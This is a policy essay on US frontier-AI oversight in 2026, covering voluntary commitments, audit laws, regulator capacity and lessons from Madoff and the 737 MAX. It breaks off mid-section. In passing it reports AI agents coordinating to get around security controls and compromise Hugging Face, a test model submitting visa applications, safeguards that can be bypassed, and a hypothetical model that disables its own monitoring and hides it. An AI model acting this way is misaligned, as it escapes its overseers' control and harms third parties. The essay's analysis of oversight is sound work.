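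The researchers acknowledge that their results provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts give companies more credibility when they lobby regulators directly. None of the experiments involved AI or disclosure, so they don't show whether a developer's openness would make a legislator less inclined to regulate.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

The federal government spent much of 2026 setting up voluntary arrangements with developers. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could:

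- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those partners, who would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government could see a model well before the public does. But the order covers only hacking risks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

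The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, partly over concerns about its longer review window, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the final order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", as quoted in the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

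Other lawyers doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray used the phrase "mandatory implications" in the subtitle of its client alert, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and pointed to the classified benchmarks and the government-managed review window. A developer that declined to take part might reasonably worry about its relations with the government, a large potential customer.

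A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the agencies had finished the framework on time, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

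The companies therefore knew more about the terms than the people who might campaign for a law. In the invented example, advocates need to know *v* before they can decide whether to accept it. While the framework is secret, they might overestimate what developers share and give up a worthwhile campaign, or keep campaigning for access that officials already have.

### The planned standards body

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an American organization to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He argued that the pace of progress required "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" testing (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). He proposed modeling the organization on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers.

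OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had written that most of the funding would probably have to come from industry to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing. Industry funding would answer the critics' point about pay, but it would also make the testers financially dependent on the companies they test.

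The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it looks, because American law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up their safety group without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people cited in The Information's article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Unless a law later made membership compulsory, a developer that disliked a test result could presumably leave, and one that expected to fail could stay out.

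Smaller companies may object to joining. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them and whose interests they protect. His complaint is a reason to doubt that a body founded by three large companies would attract the whole industry. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that partial membership would weaken demand for a law less than full membership would.

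### The Joint Commitment

Pressure for new rules grew in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on September 12 for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as did Elon Musk. Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", but on September 29 he met the companies' leaders and announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* noted that they signed as calls for tighter guardrails mounted.

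The accord has four layers, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

1. Companies adopt controls on their frontier models.
2. They monitor those controls internally.
3. Independent auditors check them.
4. The company's board oversees the work.

Duball adds that the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and that an independent board committee should review internal progress reports. The White House announced no way to enforce any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex. Critics of disclosure say much the same about officials, although an auditor would face the same complexity.

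The accord seems to be a weak way of informing the public. Duball describes reports that go to a company's own board, and mentions no duty to publish the auditors' findings or send them to the government. A company could keep every promise Duball describes without telling outsiders anything new about its models. The accord might still make models safer, but it would do little to help legislators decide what a law should require.

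*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that the signatory companies had since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If they meet the first deadline, they will have auditors a full year before the earliest date on which Illinois requires an audit. Speed is an advantage of voluntary measures, although a company can also abandon them quickly.

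### The Clayton task force

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal work on AI. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press story *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

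The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders warned companies they would not put up with late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system that developers would use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

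A reporting system like this could give officials information that SB 53 does not. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody usually falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, but it could be the kind of early warning Michael wants. The leaders did not explain in their warning what they would do to a company that kept quiet.

At its first meeting, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, which fits the June order's stance against burdensome regulation. It is a little odd that the administration is demanding prompt reports while giving companies little reason to fear a reporting law. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies volunteer because they face the threat of a law. The government may instead be relying on other threats, such as prosecution, lost contracts or public criticism by the president.

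### What the four largest developers have asked for

OpenAI has asked for federal rules. According to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites, in September it backed the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require outside assessors. The company is also helping to set up the standards body, so it evidently does not see industry standards and legislation as alternatives.

Anthropic supported California's SB 53. In his September proposal for pacing frontier development, Amodei called for giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies so they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". After signing the Joint Commitment, he said AI has "very real risks" and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion.

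Google's clearest position comes from Hassabis, who wants a US-led, mostly privately funded body to test models before release. His proposal would go further than the Joint Commitment because an outside organization would examine the models themselves, but it would leave more of the work to industry than conventional regulation would.

Meta's position is less clear. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Joint Commitment "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it "a start", but neither remark shows whether he wants legislation to follow. Meta is not one of the three companies setting up the standards body, and it declined to sign the European code of practice in 2025.

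These positions make it hard to describe the companies as simply trying to avoid regulation. But a company may support a federal bill because it thinks the bill would make AI safer, because it wants its rivals to bear the same costs, or because it prefers one national standard to differing state laws. The public statements are compatible with any combination of these motives.

### Did voluntary measures forestall a law?

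Years of voluntary frameworks and system cards did not prevent California and New York from passing disclosure laws in 2025. New York settled the final version of its law in March 2026, and Illinois enacted one in July, a month after Trump's order. The Joint Commitment came too late to affect any of these decisions, but New York opened its registration portal and announced an enforcement unit after the companies signed it.

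Congress has not passed a disclosure law for frontier developers, but voluntary measures are probably not the main reason. Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act after the June order, and four senators announced their own transparency bill five days before the Joint Commitment. The Joint Commitment may have made it easier for opponents to argue that Congress could wait. Showing that it changed the outcome would require finding a bill that had been likely to pass until September and then lost support.

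There is better evidence that voluntary practices shape laws. SB 53 requires documents that large developers were already publishing, so legislators had a workable format to adopt and companies largely knew how to comply. The risk is that the law will also omit whatever the companies had chosen to leave out.

Voluntary measures that delay regulation lead to a better law only if officials learn something during the delay. Suppose a law written today would be worth 50, because officials know too little, and a law written next year, after they have learned more, would be worth 100. If each has a 60% chance of passing, waiting raises the expected benefit from 30 to 60, ignoring any harm in the meantime. But if public concern fades and next year's chance falls below 30%, waiting has a lower expected benefit than acting now.

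The task force, whose 120 days end in mid-February 2027, has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". That report could help Congress write a better law if the advisers can see what developers have told the government and if the White House, which did not publish the August testing framework, publishes their conclusions.

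## The case that disclosure needs independent checks and binding standards

Advocates of independent checks consider disclosure too weak whether a company files it under SB 53 or volunteers it. In both cases the company decides what to measure, and usually nobody outside the company checks the results. The signatories of the Joint Commitment have agreed to hire auditors, but no law stops them from backing out.

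Supporters of this view want audits by qualified bodies that the developer does not control, and legally binding standards for how safe a model, or the company's handling of it, has to be. Each is of limited use alone. Auditors can only hold a company to its own promises if the law sets no standard, and if it does set one, regulators still have to take the company's word that it complied unless someone independent checks.

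### What ARI finds missing from SB 53

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025), ARI called California's law a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national model. ARI found four things missing from the law.

The first is verification. Without it, ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so that it reaches only fairly egregious cases. Suppose a developer would save $300,000 by skipping a test it had promised to run. Even if getting caught always meant the maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would save money on average by skipping the test if the chance of getting caught was below 30%, leaving aside reputational damage. An auditor who asks for the test results every year would raise that chance considerably.

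The second is a minimum standard. ARI argues that a developer could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, and could drop any commitment by publishing a new version. ARI preferred the bill New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's final law, signed four months later, follows California's much more closely.

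ARI's other two objections apply mainly to a federal version. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily revise a definition, but Congress may take years to change a law even when most members agree. ARI would therefore let an agency adjust which models, developers and incidents the law covers. Under SB 53, a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has a duty to reduce it only if the company's own framework says so, so ARI would also give federal experts emergency powers.

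ARI wrote before SB 53 took effect, so its critique is based on the law's text, not on experience. It supports the need for audits with the California working group's conclusion, drawn from the tobacco industry, that transparency alone is insufficient. It also quotes Governor Newsom, who said that his own law "does a little, not enough". As evidence that the danger is real, it cites developers' statements that their models pose new biological risks and that they have caught people using them for cyberattacks. Those statements are decent evidence of danger, but weaker evidence that companies hide bad news, since the companies reported it themselves.

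### The letter to Senate leaders

On September 16, 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's majority and minority leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups. They asked for three things as a minimum:

- the government, and not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards;
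- independent auditing should be compulsory, with more examination of models before companies deploy them internally as well as before release;
- federal law should be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules.

The signatories accept that companies have made progress on voluntary transparency but think it will keep falling short without binding standards. They cite several whistleblowers' accounts and a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents. They also accuse companies of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The letter names no incident, whistleblower or company, so a senator could not check these claims from the letter alone.

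At least one well-known incident supports the argument that developers can lose control of their systems. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, the lawyer Goli Mahdavi describes how hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised other organizations' infrastructure. The agents were OpenAI's, and the victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

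The letter's claim that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what models can do is too strong. Developers publish long system cards, and AISI publishes results of its own tests. The claim is more plausible about companies' conduct, since outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer follows its own safety commitments.

### How an independent audit works

Someone has to choose the auditor and pay for the audit. Illinois lets the developer choose, the FRONTIER Act would limit the choice to federally licensed assessors, and a state could go further and assign the auditor.

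Anthropic published a fairly detailed design in June 2026, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. Developers would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator regularly. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and individual reviewers could have no major conflicts of interest. These rules could exclude former employees who still own shares, who may be some of the best-qualified candidates.

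The evaluator would see the developer's latest risk report and system cards unredacted. It would also have access to the company's most capable models and could expect reasonable answers to relevant questions. This is much more than a customer gets. Access to the models matters because an auditor who sees only documents cannot tell whether the tests behind them were any good.

The auditor then needs a standard to check against. In Illinois, that standard is the developer's own framework. Anthropic's evaluator would judge the company's risk report, including whether its analysis is rigorous, whether it redacts too much, and whether its risk estimate is sound. California is trying to supply standards that come from neither the company nor the auditor. Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party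 AI auditors* (2026). One, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence and integrity. The other, SB 813, provides for organizations that can assess AI systems.

In the version of SB 813 that the committee analyzed in July, a new state commission would write two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would test whether a system complies with California law, and an advanced one would test whether it substantially exceeds that minimum and follows the best emerging practice. Only auditors with proven expertise could become "independent verification organizations", qualified to judge systems against the advanced standard. The commission would review its standards at least once a year, and outside experts could propose new ones.

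California's new AI laws prepare for independent audits, but SB 813, at least as the committee described it, does not require any frontier developer to commission one. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading. SB 813 also creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard. The registry does not have to be fully running until January 1, 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

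Finally, the rules have to settle what the auditor may publish. Illinois has the company publish a redacted version of the report. Anthropic would have the evaluator publish its own review, leaving out trade secrets, national security matters and details such as the model's size. The evaluator could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review. That freedom is a useful protection when the developer is also the client, because a company that obstructs its auditor risks public criticism from it.

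### What an official could do with an audit

The untrained official in the earlier example could not interpret a report that a model had completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks. An auditor would examine that result and the material behind it, and might give the official three findings: the developer ran every test it had promised except one; its safeguards fall short of the state's standard for models that can take over a weakly defended network; and its public summary left out that the model was still improving when the computing budget ran out. The official can then demand the missing test, refer the shortfall to the attorney general and require a correction, all without knowing whether 30% is a high success rate.

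Independent audits answer much of the objection that untrained officials cannot use what they receive, because auditors interpret it for them. Audits may also use scarce specialists more efficiently. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a few strong audit teams might serve several governments, whereas each state office would struggle to hire its own experts.

The second finding depends on a standard. Without one, the auditor could report only that the company's safeguards matched its own plan, and the official would again have to decide whether the plan was adequate.

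A case from the airline industry shows how an audit and a rule can work together. As the California Assembly Committee recounts, American Airlines extended its booking program to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for creating the system. Exposure alone apparently did not make the company stop, and regulators eventually addressed the bias with rules.

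### How audits can fail

The airline's auditors had a narrow question that they could answer by running searches and looking at the order of the results. The committee's other successes are similar. Twitter users noticed that the company's image-cropping tool favored white faces, and the company later verified this. An auditor of a frontier model, by contrast, has to judge whether any of the countless tasks the model can perform could contribute to a catastrophe that has never happened. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, lists conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology among the problems California is grappling with.

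Qualified auditors are also likely to be scarce. They need the same skills as developers' own safety staff, so the argument that companies can outbid governments for talent applies to audit firms too. An audit firm can pay more than a state agency only if someone pays its fees, and a firm paid by the developer has a reason to avoid findings that would cost it a client. Johnson reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

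Those standards barely exist. SB 813 would have its commission consider whether a system's risk is "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the severity of possible harm. These factors are relevant, but they do not establish how much risk is appropriate. In 2024, Anthropic argued that the right standards were not obvious and that the way to find them was to build a prototype testing system. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests by a qualified third party for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He changed his position because he thought the risks had clearly arrived. That is a reason to act quickly, but it does not mean that anyone has worked out what score a model should need to pass.

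Officials also have to judge the auditor, because clean reports from a rigorous auditor and a lenient one may look identical. In a hypothetical set of 100 audits, 10 developers have a serious gap in their safeguards, and auditors never raise a false alarm. A rigorous auditor who catches 9 of the gaps issues 91 clean reports, one of which is wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a serious gap from 10% to about 1%. A lenient auditor who catches only 3 issues 97 clean reports, 7 of which are wrong, so the chance is still about 7% and the official has learned very little.

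A government can deal with this by supervising the auditors. Under the July version of SB 813, the commission would write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings, have conflicts of interest or keep poor records. Somebody would still have to detect these problems, perhaps by having a second team repeat a sample of audits. The commission would have seven members: two from businesses that develop or use AI, one representing civil society, one representing workers, one academic, and the heads of the state accountancy board and the attorney general's office or their designees. Only the academic would need experience in AI safety research, although the commission could consult outside experts.

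### The Senate draft

The most ambitious federal proposal for binding rules has no published text. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported its outline on September 11 from two Senate aides and other people close to the talks. Its main parts were:

- a "duty of care", under which developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks;
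- a federal power to block the release of models that the government considers unsafe, which companies could challenge in federal court;
- federal preemption of state laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

All of this was still under negotiation, including how much power the government would have. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Disclosure would then be part of enforcing the standard, because a company would have to explain its precautions to an official who could find them inadequate.

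The negotiators were Thune; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it. She has since proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.

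Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action that year, but the senators could not agree on how far it should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will have to start again.

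Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, proposed a similar trade between federal audits and state powers in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on June 4. The draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In December, Newsweek noted that nobody had formally introduced it.

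### California's plan to put evaluators inside developers

California has moved toward a stricter law. In September, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on whether evaluators should work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it and a companion bill carry out the recommendations of the administration's report and in places go further.

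The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that it is unclear whether any incident in SB 53's first year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the law's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to report them. AB 1 would amend SB 53 to widen the definition of a critical safety incident so that it covers these events. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

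Large developers would also have to accept evaluators assigned by the state. They would no longer choose their own auditors, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. An evaluator based at the company would also learn of a new internal model much sooner than one who visits once a year. An annual audit could easily have missed the six weeks of internal use that preceded Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share the staff's view of which risks matter.

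AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. The bill would therefore supply the verification and emergency response that ARI found missing from SB 53.

It would also cover more companies. Mowshowitz reports that the threshold would be 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current one. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a well-funded company with little revenue would no longer be exempt from the strictest duties.

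The bill has influential supporters, but it is not yet law. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. Individual OpenAI employees have praised it, though this does not commit the company. Mowshowitz expects it to pass in similar form once its drafters fix some technical problems. If Congress adopted the House draft as written, the federal law could conflict with some of California's requirements for testing and controlling AI development.

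### Would binding standards make the competence problem worse?

Opponents can reply that independent checks and binding standards demand more of officials who supposedly cannot read a report, because whoever sets a standard must decide which findings are acceptable. An official who cannot interpret a test is badly placed to choose its passing score. Whether a model that completes 3 of 10 simulated attacks should stay off the market, for example, depends on how well real networks are defended, what rival models can do and how much the same model would help defenders find flaws first.

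Mistakes would also do more harm, since a badly designed standard can keep a useful model off the market or give legal protection to a dangerous one. The same concern applies to SB 27, the companion to AB 1, which would let the Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research. To set that limit well, the office would need to understand how research spending leads to new abilities, which even the developers find hard to predict.

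Advocates have some answers. ARI would have agencies start from the best practices in companies' own commitments, so officials would not have to invent a standard. A duty of care lets developers choose their precautions, although the commerce secretary and then a judge might have to decide whether those precautions were reasonable. Cantwell's plan would use laboratories that already employ nuclear weapons experts, which seems sensible for nuclear risks but would help less with a model that evades its developer's control.

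Audits reduce the number of officials who need deep expertise, but those who write the standards and supervise the auditors need more of it. One good team may be enough, since its work would apply to every developer. If a government cannot recruit that team, binding standards will probably fail worse than disclosure would.

Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before they carry passengers. But aviation regulators had decades of accidents to learn from, while a standard for catastrophic AI risk has to work before the first catastrophe. A less demanding rule would let an official block a release only when an auditor finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold in the developer's own framework and the promised safeguards are missing. The official would not have to choose the threshold, but the developer would have a reason to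 set it higher.

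## Can governments understand what developers tell them?

The claim that regulators know too little to use disclosures is much truer of some public bodies than others. Britain's AISI runs its own experiments on frontier models, whereas New York's new office has only begun to hire. Officials also need more than knowledge. In two well-documented failures, one in finance and one in aviation, regulators had information that should have made them act, and ignorance was only part of the reason they didn't.

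### Five public bodies

Public figures on these bodies' staff and budgets are patchy, and some of the best available ones date from 2024 or 2025.

| Body | Staff and money | Technical background | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 to set up its predecessor; no clear public headcount | AI evaluators inside the government's measurement agency | Tests models by agreement; cannot demand access or block a release |
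| **UK AI Security Institute** | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, by its own account | Many recruits from AI companies and universities | Tests models by agreement; no legal power over releases |
| **EU AI Office** | More than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission | Technologists, lawyers and economists, plus a panel of up to 60 outside experts | Can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them and seek fines |
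| **California Office of Emergency Services** | Apparently no public figure for staff who work on frontier AI | Mainly disaster response, with a cybersecurity center | Receives reports; cannot order tests or delay a release |
| **New York's DIGIT office** | First full-time hire in September 2026; apparently no public budget figure | A research center at Binghamton University is to help | Makes rules, registers developers and receives reports |

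The expertise to interpret developers' disclosures and the legal power to require them mostly belong to different agencies. AISI could interpret nearly anything a developer sent it, but it sees only what companies agree to show. California can require a company to file a summary of its internal risks, but the office that receives it has spent most of its history preparing for earthquakes and wildfires. The EU AI Office comes closest to having both, though its strongest powers date only from August 2026, and many of its staff work on other parts of the AI Act.

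CAISI has done skilled work on a small budget. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the company's models, but it does need an American company's cooperation to test a model that the company keeps private.

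The low headcounts matter less because there are so few developers. If six companies each send California a quarterly summary of internal risks, the state receives 24 a year, about one every two weeks. Two or three good specialists could read them all carefully, but a large staff of generalists couldn't replace those specialists.

### Sorting reports in California

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is a guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice. Two of the tasks it covers depend directly on the state's competence: sorting incoming information about incidents and deciding how detailed safety frameworks should be. Ziosi and colleagues treat both as design choices for California to make early in the law's life, and expect them to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. On this view,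 the state needs a method for these tasks as much as it needs staff.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen the evaluators and assessors on whom verification depends, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The recommendation about incidents concerns the supply of information, since even an expert may have no report to assess if the law doesn't require anyone to send one.

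Emergency agencies are already used to some of the work of sorting reports by urgency. Suppose three reports arrive on the same morning. One company reports that criminals are using its model to shut down a hospital's computers. A second reports that a model switched off its own monitoring during internal work and hid this. A member of the public complains that a chatbot threatened him. A duty officer with no training in AI would correctly call the hospital and the police first.

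She could easily misjudge the monitoring report. It looks less urgent than the hospital attack because nobody is hurt, and it may turn out to be a software fault. But it could also be an early sign that the developer is losing control of its model. A specialist would ask whether the behavior occurred once or in many runs, whether the model could tell that people were watching, and whether the company's other models do the same. An officer with a printed list of these questions could ask them too, but she would need help understanding the answers.

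The tasks involved in judging a safety framework also vary widely in difficulty. A clerk can check that the framework covers all ten required matters. A careful lawyer can notice that a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" at "significant" levels of risk commits the company to nothing specific. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether a precise threshold is too high or whether the safeguards would work. Even a weak framework can comply with SB 53, so California can enforce the law as written without this technical expertise, though it would need it to recommend a better law.

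California seems to have begun hiring people with relevant knowledge. Michael Chen, a member of the Carnegie writing group, did his part of the work at the University of Oxford and has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. The earlier example of an official with no specialist to consult may therefore already be out of date there. One hire does not show that the office can judge a frontier model's safeguards, but it matters when the office has about 24 summaries a year to read.

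### What the SEC knew about Madoff

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's business between 1992 and 2008. Madoff was running what became the largest known Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations but did not find the fraud, according to a 2009 report by its Inspector General, H. David Kotz, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when he could no longer pay.

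The most detailed complaints came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose employer had asked him to match Madoff's returns. His 2005 submission listed about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff's supposed strategy required more stock-index options than existed on the exchange where he supposedly bought them. An official needed some knowledge of options to follow that argument, and Kotz found the SEC had given the work to relatively inexperienced staff.

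The SEC did not need to understand options to check whether Madoff had made the trades at all. In May 2006 he testified to SEC lawyers that his trades cleared through an account at the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of American share trades, and he gave them the account number. They did not check it, though Madoff said later that he had expected them to do so and catch him within days.

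Workload and poor organization were part of the problem. Examiners on an earlier inquiry had drafted a request to another body for independent trading data, but never sent it because the data would have taken too long to review. Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until Madoff told one of them. Kotz found no evidence that improper connections had influenced the inquiries, although Madoff's stature in the industry seems to have made staff more willing to accept implausible answers. Madoff withheld the truth, but a third party had it and would have provided it.

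Ignorance explains why the SEC did not grasp Markopolos's best argument, but not why nobody checked the account. The inquiries may even have made matters worse, because Madoff told prospective investors that the SEC had examined his firm.

An AI regulator could make the kind of check that the SEC skipped. If a system card names an outside evaluator, an official can ask the evaluator whether it ran the tests, how long it had and whether the company's summary is fair. The official doesn't need to be able to run the tests herself, but the evaluator's contract must allow it to answer.

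### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been certifying aircraft for decades when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down when it registered too steep an angle.

Much of what went wrong before the first crash came from withheld facts. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development and extended it to low-speed flight. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what airline pilots needed to learn. The group then left MCAS out of its training report, and the manuals for US airlines did not mention it.

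The FAA was also poorly placed to piece together the facts it did have. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that the certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function for the FAA to evaluate. The agency also delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees, with a few dozen FAA staff overseeing about 1,500 of them. In a 2016 survey quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 final report on the plane, 39% of the Boeing employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

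After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA had the decisive information and understood it. In December 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had already ordered new instructions for pilots. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed three months after the estimate.

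That decision is hard to attribute to ignorance, because the staff had done the calculation and their superiors decided to wait. The House committee blamed the agency's closeness to Boeing, and described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. A more charitable explanation is that officials expected the new instructions to control the risk until the fix arrived. Under either explanation, more technical staff might not have changed the outcome.

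The most useful warning for AI may be that paperwork can be split among different readers. The public reads a developer's framework, California receives its internal-risk summaries, and CAISI or AISI may test the model under a separate agreement. Each could learn about part of a danger without anyone seeing all of it, and California's law does not expressly allow the office that receives the summaries to share them.

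### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government moved much faster than the FAA had, and many experts thought it had misread the evidence.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It has the same foundation as Mythos 5, which the company had restricted to selected customers because of its hacking ability, but Fable 5 has safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Two days later, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that someone could get around those safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering the administration's request for feedback, so the warning came from another company and did not result from a disclosure law.

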